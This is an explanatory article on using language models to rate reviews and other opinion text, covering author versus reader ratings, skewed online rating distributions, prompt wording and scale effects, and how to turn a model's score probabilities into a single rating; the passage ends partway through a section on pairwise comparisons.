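# Language models as raters of reviews and other subjective text, and how well their star ratings agree with human ones

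## Star ratings, and what it means for a language model to give one

A star rating sums up a reviewer's opinion of a product, film or service on a short ordered scale, usually one to five. On most review sites, it appears beside a text by the same person. A language model can read that text without the stars and give its own rating. Researchers and companies use models this way to rate large amounts of opinion text, and how useful those ratings are depends on how well they agree with the ones people gave.

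McAuley Lab's *Amazon Reviews'23*, a public collection of 571.54 million Amazon reviews from 1996 to 2023, includes a review of a beauty product, apparently hair for making locs. The buyer found it "lightweight and soft but much too small for my liking", would have preferred two of them together, and does not intend to buy it again. The review is titled "Meh" and gives three stars. Someone who saw only the body might well have guessed two, since the praise is brief and the buyer won't buy it again, but the title raises that guess. The rating does not appear in the text, so a human or machine rater has to infer from tone and content how many stars this particular buyer gave.

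Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *LLM Predictive Scoring and Validation*, used survey comments for the same task. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the comments of about 10,000 baseball fans, one comment at a time, and asked it to estimate the rating from 0 to 10 that each fan had given the day at the ballpark. They did not give the model any other survey answers, the result of the game or examples of rated comments.

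A language model can perform a task without worked examples because of how developers train it. Researchers call a request without such examples "zero-shot". Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing a review but unreliable at answering a question about one. They then train it further on written requests paired with suitable responses, a step called instruction tuning. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) credit this step, together with training on human feedback, with much of the models' ability to perform a task from a description alone.

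Most opinion text has no star rating, including answers to open survey questions, social media posts and messages to a support desk. Even some professional critics on the film site Rotten Tomatoes gave no explicit rating, as Pang and Lee (2005) noted in *Seeing stars*. An organisation with thousands of such texts cannot pay people to read them all, as Hong and colleagues point out, but a model's rating of each text would at least let the organisation follow opinion from day to day. A model's rating is mostly unnecessary for reviews that already have stars, but those reviews can be used to test the method because the same person wrote the text and chose the rating.

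Model ratings also have a smaller use on reviews that already have stars. Winter, Zacharias and Hartwig (2026), in *Using LLMs as sentiment analyzers to predict review helpfulness*, treat a gap between the model's rating and the reviewer's as a possible sign that the review is confusing, and test whether other shoppers find such reviews less helpful.

### An ordered scale, and whose rating it is

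Stars form an ordinal scale. Four stars are better than three, but the step from one to two may not be the same size as the step from four to five. Hong and colleagues raise the same doubt about their 0 to 10 scale. Both are Likert-type ratings, meaning answers chosen from a short ordered scale. Because the stars are ordered, a model that gives four stars instead of five makes a much smaller mistake than if it had given one. The uncertain size of the steps matters when someone averages the stars, because an average assumes that all steps are equal.

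People also use the same scale in different ways. Pang and Lee quote Rotten Tomatoes' advice that two and a half stars out of four was always a negative verdict from Roger Ebert and James Berardinelli, while Eric Lurio graded so leniently that two stars out of five could be positive. A model given a single review has no way to determine which sort of critic wrote it.

This is one reason to distinguish the author's rating, given by the writer of the text, from a reader's rating, given by someone else after reading it. Hong and colleagues illustrate the difference with a fan who rates the day a 10 and then writes about slow concession lines, forty-dollar parking and a lost game. The model returns a 5. That is far from the author's rating, but it may be a quite reasonable description of what the text conveys, and many human readers would presumably give a similar rating.

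Winter and colleagues collected both kinds of rating. They drew 400 reviews from a set of 28,900 product reviews with their authors' star ratings, spreading the sample evenly over the five star levels and over different types of product. They showed these reviews, without the stars, to 1,063 people, each of whom read one and guessed the rating its author had given. This task differs from that of an annotator instructed to mark how positive a text sounds, although the two sets of labels may look identical.

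Research on emotion in text has examined the gap between writers and readers more directly than research on star ratings has. *EmoBank* (2022) describes a collection of sentences with separate labels for the writer's emotion and the reader's. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues compared outsiders' labels with the emotions that writers reported. Human annotators and language models both fell well short of matching the writers' reports, though the models came somewhat closer. In *Uncovering the Limits of Text-based Emotion Detection* (2021), a trained classifier had an F1 score, a measure of correct labelling that runs from 0 to 1, of 0.246 against readers' labels and 0.181 against writers' own.

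Readers can also agree with one another and still misunderstand the author. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026) reports that when readers described the event behind a social media post, their accounts resembled each other more than they resembled the author's. Emotion labels differ from star ratings, so the sizes of these gaps do not carry over. But I think the warning still applies to anyone who checks model ratings against those of hired annotators and then makes claims about what customers felt.

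### Which ratings people give

Online reviewers favour the ends of the scale. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, collected 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024 on Trustpilot, a site where customers review businesses. *Deep Learning Sentiment Analysis of Amazon.com Reviews and Ratings* (2019) gives the counts for about 3.5 million Amazon product reviews. In rounded shares, the two sets look like this:

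| Stars | Trustpilot | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72% | 62% |
| 4 | 8% | 18% |
| 3 | 3% | 7% |
| 2 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 15% | 8% |

A bar chart of either column, from one star up to five, is roughly J-shaped. The mean on Trustpilot is 4.18, though only one reviewer in thirteen gave four stars. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2018), in *The Extreme Distribution of Online Reviews*, examined over 280 million reviews from 25 platforms and found the same pattern, with most ratings at the positive end, few in the middle and some at the bottom. Sites where people review many items tend to have fewer extreme ratings.

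The distribution of online ratings depends largely on who writes reviews. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) separates two effects. People mostly buy what they expect to like, which pushes ratings up (acquisition bias), and buyers with a middling experience often do not post a rating, which leaves few ratings in the middle (underreporting bias). *Measurement of Trustworthiness of the Online Reviews* (2022) describes a small test in which Amazon ratings of a music CD formed a U, but ratings from 66 students came close to a bell curve. The sample is small, but the contrast is what we would expect if these selection effects shape online ratings.

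Asking customers for reviews also changes the mix of ratings. In *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (2016), reviews that shops had requested by email gave four or five stars more often than spontaneous reviews did, and one or two stars far less often. The share of three-star reviews was about the same. In *Ask More, Hear Less*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied the game store Steam, which began prompting players for reviews in October 2019. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000, and the prompt raised the share of positive reviews. Steam reviewers can only give a thumb up or down, so the data cannot show how prompting affects middling ratings.

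On Trustpilot, reviews without a confirmed transaction averaged about one star lower than verified reviews of the same company. Lerman and colleagues suggest that unhappy customers may prefer anonymity, or that businesses invite satisfied customers to leave verified reviews.

This affects how well results from starred reviews apply to unrated text. Among the baseball fans in the survey by Hong and colleagues, 49% gave a 9 or 10, 7% gave 0 to 2, and 44% gave 3 to 8. On Trustpilot, 13% of reviews gave two, three or four stars. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but survey comments evidently contain many more lukewarm opinions than a typical review site. The J shape also makes agreement figures harder to interpret, because a rater that always answered "five" would be right on 72% of the Trustpilot reviews.

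### From trained classifiers to prompted models

Early work on opinion in text mostly sorted it into positive and negative. Pang and Lee studied the finer problem of predicting a review's rating, which they called rating inference, and first tested whether people could do it. They compared pairs of film reviews by the same critic, with the ratings removed, and judged which review was more positive or whether they were equal. They were always right when the true ratings differed by at least a star and a half, right 83% of the time at one star, and right 69% of the time at half a star. Guessing would have given 33%. These figures are rough because there were only two subjects, whose results differed a good deal, and only 67 pairs at the half-star distance.

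They then trained support vector machines, classifiers that learn boundaries between classes from labelled examples, on the reviews of four critics. One version treated the ratings as unrelated categories. Another used regression, which predicts a position on a line and so takes into account that three stars are closer to four than to one. A third method, metric labelling, adjusted a classifier's initial ratings so that similar reviews received similar ratings. It measured similarity by the share of positive sentences in each review. This adjustment often helped. On a mixed collection of 5,394 reviews by 496 authors, the best version chose the correct class out of four 54.6% of the time, compared with 38.8% for always choosing the most common class. Pang and Lee had limited trust in that result because they doubted that different authors meant the same thing by their stars.

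Five classes later became the usual format. The SST-5 benchmark, from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, uses sentences from film reviews that paid annotators labelled from very negative to very positive, so its labels are readers' ratings. The five-class Yelp and Amazon benchmarks use the stars reviewers gave, with equal numbers of reviews at each level, which removes the J shape. Researchers trained neural networks on such data and later used it to fine-tune language models, which means they took a general model and continued training it on rated examples.

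Prompted models do not need those examples. Winter and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to predict each review's star rating from its text, and found that it was about as accurate as, or more accurate than, four classifiers trained for the task.

### Predicting a rating before there is a review

Recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, perform a different task with a similar name, rating prediction. Kang and colleagues define it as predicting how a user will rate a new item, given that user's past ratings. In one of their prompts, they list films with their genres and the user's ratings, then ask what the same user would give *The Player*, a comedy drama from 1992. The model has no text by the user about the film to draw on.

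Without a review to read, the model must estimate a person's taste from their past choices, and general knowledge of films is of limited help. On MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, the zero-shot predictions of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 were off by 0.785 stars on average, slightly more than the 0.778 stars from using each film's average rating as the prediction.

In *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, Ryu and Yanaka (2025) came closer to rating from text by adding the user's reviews of five other items to the prompt. The models' predictions then followed the order of the true ratings more closely. Having a model first write an imaginary review of the new item, as if it were the user, was also promising, especially for smaller models. A model that rates an existing text can read the real review, so error figures from recommender studies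 are weak evidence of how well it will do.

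## The wording, scale and examples in the request

A language model rates a review in response to a written request, or prompt. Most parts of a prompt have several reasonable versions, and the choice between them can change the rating. A complete prompt for star ratings might look like this:

```
A customer bought a product and reviewed it online. Estimate how
many stars the customer gave, using this scale:
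1 = very dissatisfied
2 = dissatisfied
3 = neither satisfied nor dissatisfied
4 = satisfied
5 = very satisfied
Answer with a single digit and no other text.
```

Review: The strap snapped on day two and nobody answered my emails.
Stars: 1

Review: Does the job. The lid is stiff and it cost more than I expected.
Stars: 3

Review: I have bought this for years and would not use anything else.
Stars: 5

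Review: [the review to rate]
Stars:
```

The reviews here are invented, but the parts are typical: a question, a scale with a description of each number, an output format, some worked examples and the text to rate. The model continues the pattern in the examples by writing a digit after the last "Stars:". *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same parts in its prompt for film reviews, Yelp reviews and social media posts, with five examples for each rating.

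### What the question asks for

The prompt above asks for the author's rating. Wang and colleagues instead called the task sentiment classification and used a scale from "very negative" to "very positive", which describes the text. They used this wording both for the SST-5 film sentences, which readers labelled, and for Yelp reviews, which are labelled with their authors' star ratings.

For most reviews, the two questions should have the same answer. The answers can differ when someone gives a high rating but writes mostly complaints, like the baseball fan in the survey by Hong and colleagues. Their prompt asked for the fan's own rating and the model still answered far too low, so asking the right question is evidently not enough to get an accurate rating.

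For ordinary reviews, it is unclear how much it matters which rating the prompt asks for. Wang and colleagues varied eight features of the prompt, task and model, including the grammar of the instruction, but not this one. A sensible default is to ask for whichever rating the human labels record.

Much of the other evidence on prompts comes from the related task of using a language model to grade text that other models have written. In *JudgeMoE*, Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested three styles of prompt on two small open models that graded summaries, dialogue replies and translations. In all 12 comparisons, the models' scores agreed less well with human scores when the prompt was worded as a rubric (a set of grading criteria) than when it was plain. A more critically worded prompt produced better agreement than the plain one in four of the 12. More elaborate instructions therefore don't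 reliably improve agreement with human scores.

### The scale and its anchors

A model's ratings can depend on whether the prompt explains what the numbers mean. When Wang and colleagues removed the description of the scale from prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and left only the numbered examples, accuracy fell by just 3.7 percentage points. They then reversed the numbering, so that 1 meant very positive and 5 very negative, and relabelled the examples to match. The share of texts on which this reversal changed the model's verdict was 48.8 percentage points higher without the description than with it, presumably because the model followed the usual convention that a higher number is better. Adding a sentence to say that the labels were ordered made little difference. A prompt for a survey on which 1 is the best mark, as in German schools, should therefore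 state the direction of the scale.

Fewer rating classes make the task easier. Merging the five classes into three raised accuracy by 25 points, and merging them into two raised it by 44, although the two-class version also left out the neutral texts. Spearman correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of ratings order the texts, rose by only about 0.025 in both cases, so the model was hardly any better at ordering them. Accuracy rose mostly because the model no longer had to separate neighbouring ratings, and someone who needs star ratings would lose that detail.

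The range of the rating scale may also matter. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on every scale. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral 7B. The items came from six tasks, 25 from each.

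For each item, they compared the students' average score with the models' average. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls when the sets order the items differently or when one set is generally higher than the other.

| Task | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
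| Toxicity of a text (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral quality of a decision (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Quality of a summary (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness of an answer (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Quality of a chatbot's answer (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale overall and in four of the six tasks, but the best scale varied by model. GPT-4o, Qwen and DeepSeek agreed best with the students on 0 to 5 (for GPT-4o, 0.816, against 0.760 on 0 to 10 and 0.810 on 0 to 100). Llama tied between 0 to 5 and 0 to 100, while Gemini and Mistral did best on 0 to 100. The lead of 0 to 5 over 0 to 100 is small, and another sample of 150 items could well reverse it. The evidence against 0 to 10 is somewhat stronger. Agreement depended much more on the task than on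 the scale.

The students in this study changed scale along with the models, whereas in review rating the reviewers have already given their one to five stars and only the model's scale can change. Someone could ask the model for a score out of 100 and convert it to stars, but a model's judgment can change with the scale. Li, Zhao and colleagues converted each model's scores on the three scales to a common range and compared them. The average agreement between scales (ICC) was about 0.95 for toxicity but 0.74 for chatbot answers, where Mistral's was only 0.48.

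Liu and colleagues reported less stable results when they tested five ranges (1 to 3, 1 to 5, 1 to 7, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100) with small open models. Each range was the best for at least one of 30 combinations of dataset and model. For each of 24 combinations, they then used one part of the human-scored data to choose a scoring setup and another part to test it. The chosen setups gave an average Spearman correlation of 0.187, well above the 0.149 from always using 1 to 5 but only slightly above the 0.181 from always using 1 to 10. Choosing the best setup with hindsight would have given 0.257.

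One likely reason the longer scale did better here and worse for Li, Zhao and colleagues is that Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the scores, while ICC also falls when scores run too high or too low. A longer scale produces fewer ties, which can improve the order even if the scores are too high or too low. The models and tasks also differed, and neither study included star ratings of reviews. I would start with the scale the reviewers used, since the results are then easy to compare with theirs, and change it only if a test on rated reviews shows a clear gain.

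### Worked examples

Worked examples show the model how people have used the scale, but adding more of them can make the ratings worse. Wang and colleagues' standard prompt had 25 examples for a five-point scale. Compared with that prompt, Qwen3-8B was 7.1 percentage points more accurate with no examples and 4.4 points more accurate with one per rating. However, reversing the numbering changed fewer verdicts when the prompt contained examples. Larger models may make better use of a long list, but the accuracy result is a good reason to try a prompt without examples first.

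An example can also pull other ratings towards its own score. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) describe noticing this while using a model to grade a financial advice assistant. When they added one example of an answer worth 4 points, the scores of unrelated answers shifted.

Researchers added a reference answer with a stated score to the prompt. When that score was between 1 and 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models tended to give the answers they were grading a similar score. A reference answer with the full 5 points produced some of the best agreement with human scores, although it changed between 35% and 49% of the models' individual scores.

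The advice to use a full-mark reference is hard to apply to reviews. A perfect answer to a question shows the model what a correct answer contains, but a review doesn't deserve more stars for resembling a five-star review of something else. An example may well pull the model's ratings of reviews towards its own score too, which is a reason to include examples from every point of the scale, or none. By this standard, the prompt at the start of this section should also have two-star and four-star examples.

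The order of the examples also matters. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues tested ten models from seven providers on 200 SST-5 sentences. Rearranging the same 25 examples changed the rating of 10% of sentences for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 33% for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other models in between. Moving some or all of the examples after the sentence being rated changed the rating of between 13.5% and 61.5% of sentences, depending on the model. The highest figure was for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose accuracy fell by 26 percentage points when all the examples came last. That layout puts the blank for the answer in the middle of the prompt, so some loss of accuracy is unsurprising. A sentence counts towards these percentages if any of several arrangements changed its rating, so they are higher than they would be for a single change.

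Wang and colleagues also asked Qwen3-8B to compare each new text with five examples, one for each rating, and pick the closest in sentiment. They repeated this with five sets of examples and both directions of numbering, and took a majority vote for each direction. Accuracy stayed about the same, while the share of ratings that changed with the direction of numbering fell by 18 percentage points. Part of that gain presumably comes from the voting, and the method needs ten requests per text instead of one. Comparing the text with one example at a time reduced both accuracy and stability.

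### Order, names and layout

Some changes to the prompt alter the ratings without altering its meaning. Reversing the numbering changed 8.5% of verdicts for GPT-5.4, the most stable of the ten models on this test, and 19.5% for the two least stable. Part of the effect could be ordinary variation between runs, so Wang and colleagues also sent the same prompt twice with a setting that lets answers vary. Repeating the prompt changed 0% to 16% of verdicts, and reversing the numbering changed 9.5% to 21%. The difference was statistically clear for six of the ten models.

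Li, Dou and colleagues made similar changes to prompts for grading answers. When they listed the score descriptions from 5 to 1 instead of 1 to 5, GPT-4o changed 20% to 24% of its scores, depending on the dataset. The much smaller Qwen3-8B changed 32% to 46%. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals changed 16% to 23% of GPT-4o's scores.

Yet the new scores agreed with human scores about as well as the old ones did. On BiGGen Bench, a collection of model answers with human scores, GPT-4o's Spearman correlation with the human scores was 0.567 with the ordinary prompt, 0.584 with the descriptions in reverse order and 0.575 with Roman numerals. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o's scores by less than 0.3 points on average. Such changes might barely affect an average of thousands of ratings, unless they mostly go in one direction, but they matter more to anyone who acts on the rating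 of a single review.

Li, Dou and colleagues recommend trying unconventional layouts, such as listing the scores in descending order or labelling them with letters. This seems weak as general advice, because the effect varied by model. Roman numerals mostly improved GPT-4o's agreement with the reference scores but tended to reduce agreement for DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models.

In Wang and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-8B, naming the ratings "Option_1" to "Option_5" raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points compared with plain digits, and letters raised it by 2.2. Putting each text and its label on one line instead of separate lines lowered accuracy by 7.9 points. Labels in words, such as "negative", raised accuracy slightly but made the model's answers change far more often when the researchers reversed the labels. Those changes may be due more to the test than to the labels, because "negative",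 unlike a digit, has a meaning of its own.

A prompt that suits one model may not suit another, which is a reason to test it again when switching models. With the standard prompt, Gemma3-12B and Granite-4-8B were more accurate than Qwen3-8B, by 11.4 and 9.1 percentage points respectively. Wang and colleagues then combined the features that had given Qwen3-8B its best accuracy into one prompt. With that prompt, Gemma3-12B and Granite-4-8B were less accurate than Qwen3-8B, by 2.3 and 9.6 points.

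### The output format, and whether to ask for a reason

Asking for a single digit makes the answer easy for a program to read, but the model may still generate hidden text first. Several models in Wang and colleagues' test did so, and Qwen3.7-Plus produced about 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of hidden text per answer. Three of the four models with the most hidden text also changed their answers most often when the same prompt was repeated. The test covered only ten models, and it does not show that the hidden text caused the changes.

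The prompt can also ask for a reason. Li, Dou and colleagues had their models write feedback on an answer before scoring it, a common format when models grade other models. This order is meant to make the model consider the evidence before it chooses a score.

Asking a model to give a reason for its verdict may make it less accurate on reviews. 佐藤 and 新納 (Sato and Shinnou, 2025), in *LLM を利用した Zero Shot 評判分析の性能調査*, asked three models whether 300 Japanese Amazon reviews were positive or negative. All three were less accurate when asked for a reason: GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 94.3%, the Japanese model Swallow from 93.3% to 90%, and GPT-3.5 from 90% to 85.7%. Sato and Shinnou suggest that judging a review requires little step-by-step reasoning, and that explaining the verdict gives the model a second task.

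The drop is only four reviews for GPT-4o and 13 for GPT-3.5. In 18 cases, however, GPT-3.5 replied that it could not decide, although the prompt told it to always answer, and those non-answers could account for its whole drop. The test also had no star ratings, and the paper does not specify whether the reason came before or after the verdict.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering was 3 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary version and less sensitive to the position of the examples, but reversing the numbering changed more of its verdicts. Giving a reason before the number can also change the score probabilities, so a short test with and without one is worthwhile.

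### Answering in words instead of numbers

In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for a sentence or two instead of a number, then placed that answer on a five-point scale by its similarity to five reference statements. They call this semantic similarity rating.

The method relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. An embedding model produces one for the answer and one for each reference statement, from "very unlikely to buy" to "very likely to buy" in substance. Cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings, then measures how close the answer is to each statement. If s_r is the similarity to the statement for rating r, and s_min is the lowest of the five, the probability of rating r is:

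p(r) = (s_r − s_min) / [(s_1 − s_min) + … + (s_5 − s_min)]

Suppose the similarities for ratings 1 to 5 are 0.42, 0.44, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.54. Subtracting 0.42 leaves 0, 0.02, 0.08, 0.18 and 0.12, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by that total gives probabilities of 0%, 5%, 20%, 45% and 30%, with an average rating of 4. Without the subtraction, the five probabilities would be almost equal, because embeddings of opposite statements about buying a product are quite similar. But the subtraction always gives the least similar statement a probability of zero. Maier and colleagues reduced this effect by averaging the results over six sets of statements.

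They tested the method on 57 surveys about new personal care products, with 9,300 human respondents in total. For each respondent, a model received details such as age and income, played that person, and said how likely it was to buy the product. They compared semantic similarity rating with two alternatives: asking directly for a number from 1 to 5, and asking for a written answer that the same model converted to a number in a second request.

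The table gives two results for each method. The first is the similarity between the model's rating distribution and the human one, where 1 means identical. The second is the correlation between the model's average product ratings and people's, as a percentage of the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents.

| Model and material shown | Direct number | Words, then number | Text similarity |
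|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, image | 0.26; 81.7% | 0.72; 84.7% | 0.88; 90.2% |
| GPT-4o, text only | 0.36; 89.6% | 0.64; 69.2% | 0.84; 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, image | 0.39; 80.2% | 0.59; 92.1% | 0.80; 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, text only | 0.45; 67.5% | 0.62; 73.5% | 0.80; 73.0% |

Semantic similarity rating gave much more realistic rating distributions in every case. When asked directly, the models mostly answered 3 and almost never 1 or 5, while people mostly chose 4 or 5. The results for ranking products were less consistent. With text alone, GPT-4o's direct numbers tracked people's preferences better than its converted answers did, and for Gemini the second request did about as well as text similarity.

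Ratings can also be poor even when their distribution is realistic. When Maier and colleagues left out the personal details, Gemini's distributions came even closer to the human ones, at 0.91. But the second measure fell from 92% to 50%, using the best set of reference statements in each case. The models now rated products favourably in general and were much worse at distinguishing those people liked from those they did not.

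The researchers also adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do less well elsewhere. Some of the researchers work for Colgate-Palmolive, which sells personal care products.

All of these results come from simulated survey respondents, and Maier and colleagues did not test the method on reviews. A review already expresses an opinion in words, so one could compare it directly with statements about satisfaction. But a long review may discuss delivery, price and several features, so its similarity to each statement might depend as much on topic as on opinion. A model could first summarise how satisfied the reviewer seems, which would make the task more like the one in the study. Either version would need new reference statements and a test against the star ratings reviewers gave.

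## Turning the model's probabilities into one rating

Before a model answers with a digit, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including the digits 1 to 5, so obtaining probabilities doesn't require embeddings or reference statements. Ordinary decoding outputs the most likely token and discards the other probabilities.

Suppose a model gives one review a 5% probability of three stars, 55% of four and 40% of five. For a second review, the probabilities are 40%, 55% and 5%. Four stars is the most likely rating for both, but the average ratings are 4.35 and 3.65. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves formally that a single whole-number score can hide such differences, while a score based on all the probabilities preserves them.

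The average is the sum of the ratings, each multiplied by its probability. A little probability usually goes to tokens that are not ratings, such as a word or a line break, so the five probabilities should first be divided by their total.

### Mode, median and mean

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* that the best way to summarize the probabilities depends on how the user measures mistakes, so the average is not always the best choice. They call choosing the summary this way regression-aware inference.

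Let p(r) be the probability of r stars and v the rating to report. If only exact matches count, v is correct with probability p(v), so the best choice is the most likely rating, or mode. Ordinary decoding is therefore the right method for this goal.

The rating v that minimises the expected absolute error, meaning the expected distance between v and the true rating, is the median, the point with half of the probability on either side. Raising v slightly moves it closer to every rating above it and further from every rating at or below it, so this reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above v.

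Squared error penalises large mistakes more heavily. If m is the mean, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

Σ p(r) (r − v)² = Σ p(r) (r − m)² + (m − v)²

The first part does not depend on v, and the second is zero when v equals m. The best choice is therefore the mean.

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of a review that says only that a keyboard suits fast typists. A model might give it a probability of 0.3 for one star, 0.3 for three and 0.4 for five. The mode is then 5, the median 3 and the mean 3.2, with these expected results:

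| Reported rating | Chance of exact match | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 40% | 1.80 | 6.00 |
| 3 (median) | 30% | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| 3.2 (mean) | 0% | 1.44 | 2.76 |

A mean rating such as 3.2 stars can't exactly match a reviewer's rating, because reviewers give only whole stars. Rounding the mean gives a whole number of stars but loses some detail.

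Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *REAL* that the mean also maximises Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings follow a straight line. Stretching or shifting all the means by the same amount does not change that correlation, so ratings can correlate highly with human ones and still be too high or too low.

These results all assume that the probabilities are correct, meaning, for example, that 40% of people who wrote reviews like the keyboard one gave five stars. A model's probabilities may be far from correct, in which case the summary that is best in theory may not be best in practice.

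### The gain on Amazon reviews

Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues tested the idea on 1,500 Amazon reviews with PaLM-2, a family of Google models from 2023. They drew 16 answers per review and took the median to reduce mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in stars from the reviewer's rating. They also tested how well the mean ordered the reviews, using a score that is 1 when every review ranks above all those with fewer stars.

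| PaLM-2 model | MAE, likeliest | MAE, median | Order, likeliest | Order, mean | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.495 | 0.474 | 0.870 | 0.942 | 1.064 |
| Middle | 0.301 | 0.285 | 0.900 | 0.958 | 0.753 |
| Large | 0.294 | 0.291 | 0.925 | 0.964 | 0.361 |

Entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the scale, and it is zero when they are all the same. The large model's answers varied least, and the median reduced its error by only 0.003 stars. That gain depended on giving more likely answers extra weight. With a plain median of answers drawn at the standard setting, its error was 0.298, slightly worse than with ordinary decoding. The improvement in order, however, remained clear at every model size.

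These models are old, but the pattern also appeared in a later family, Google's Gemma-2. *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemma-2 models on three categories of Amazon reviews. Without further training, averaging 32 answers reduced the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, by at most 0.03 stars and sometimes not at all. Averaging takes little enough compute to be worth trying, but these results give little reason to expect it to make the ratings much more accurate.

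### Ties, and reasoning before the score

Averaging looks much more useful when the task is to choose the better of two texts. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) used GPT-4o and three small open models to grade pairs of chatbot answers in which people had already judged one answer better. The mean picked that answer more often than the mode did in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, tasks and prompts.

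When the model scores each answer separately, the mean score does better than the likeliest score mostly because it breaks ties. GPT-4o, scoring from 1 to 9 without written reasoning, gave both answers the same likeliest score on 17% of the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. Each tie counted as half correct. The mean picked the better answer on 72% of those tied pairs, which alone would raise overall accuracy by almost four percentage points. Overall accuracy rose from 84.0% to 88.0%. The small model Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of the pairs, and its accuracy rose from 72.2% to 79.3%.

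Fewer ties would likewise help someone sort reviews from worst to best. But a tiny difference between two scores is enough to break a tie correctly, so the 92 wins are only weak evidence that an average is closer to the reviewer's stars.

When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale to 99 points, the most likely scores from GPT-4o, which ordinary decoding returns, tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more than before. Ties between rounded means fell from 16% to 3%. The most likely score was evidently still one of the same few numbers, even though the model's probabilities contained finer distinctions.

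They also compared prompts with and without a brief explanation before the score. Explaining first narrowed the probabilities, reducing the typical spread of GPT-4o's scores from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. When the models scored answers and the researchers used the mean, leaving out the explanation gave better results in 30 of 40 comparisons. On RewardBench, when the models scored each answer separately, leaving it out raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points for the mean but only 1.4 for the mode.

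A likely reason is that the explanation commits the model to a verdict. Once it has written that a review is "mostly positive", it will almost certainly give a 4, even if another explanation would have led to a 3. The probabilities then reflect that one explanation rather than the full range of ratings the model might give. Averaging over several explanations would restore some of that range but take more compute.

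The study used only one style of explanation for each type of task, and reasoning first is not always harmful, because training can change the result. In *TRACT*, Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral to write its reasoning and then produce an accurate mean. Its average Pearson correlation with reference scores was 0.650, compared with 0.623 for the same kind of training without reasoning and 0.557 for standard training with reasoning.

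### Heaped scores and comparisons between texts

The most thorough comparison of these methods on opinion text comes from political science. Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, used three collections in which people had compared pairs of texts:

- 334 survey answers about immigration, compared by how much fear or worry they expressed
- 935 advertisements from the 2008 US Senate elections, compared by how negative they were about the candidates
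- 3,499 statements from congressional hearings, compared by how much the speaker was grandstanding, or making political points instead of seeking information

To turn those comparisons into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each text i a position z(i) on a line. The probability that text i beats text j is:

P(i beats j) = e^z(i) / (e^z(i) + e^z(j))

Two texts at the same position each win half the time, and a text one unit higher wins about 73% of the time. Licht and colleagues found the positions that best fit all the human choices and used them as the human scores for the rest of the study.

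They then asked five open Llama and Qwen models to score each text from 1 to 9. The models' scores showed heaping, meaning that they piled up on a few numbers, which differed from model to model. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. The human scores showed no heaping. Training data may be one cause, because some numbers are far more common in text than others. In one large training collection, "25 percent" appears about five times as often as "24 percent" or "26 percent".

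Licht and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was the probability-weighted mean. The second was to show the model two texts at a time, ask which was more fearful, negative or grandstanding, and fit a Bradley-Terry model to its answers. People tend to be more reliable when comparing texts than when scoring them one by one, so language models might have been too.

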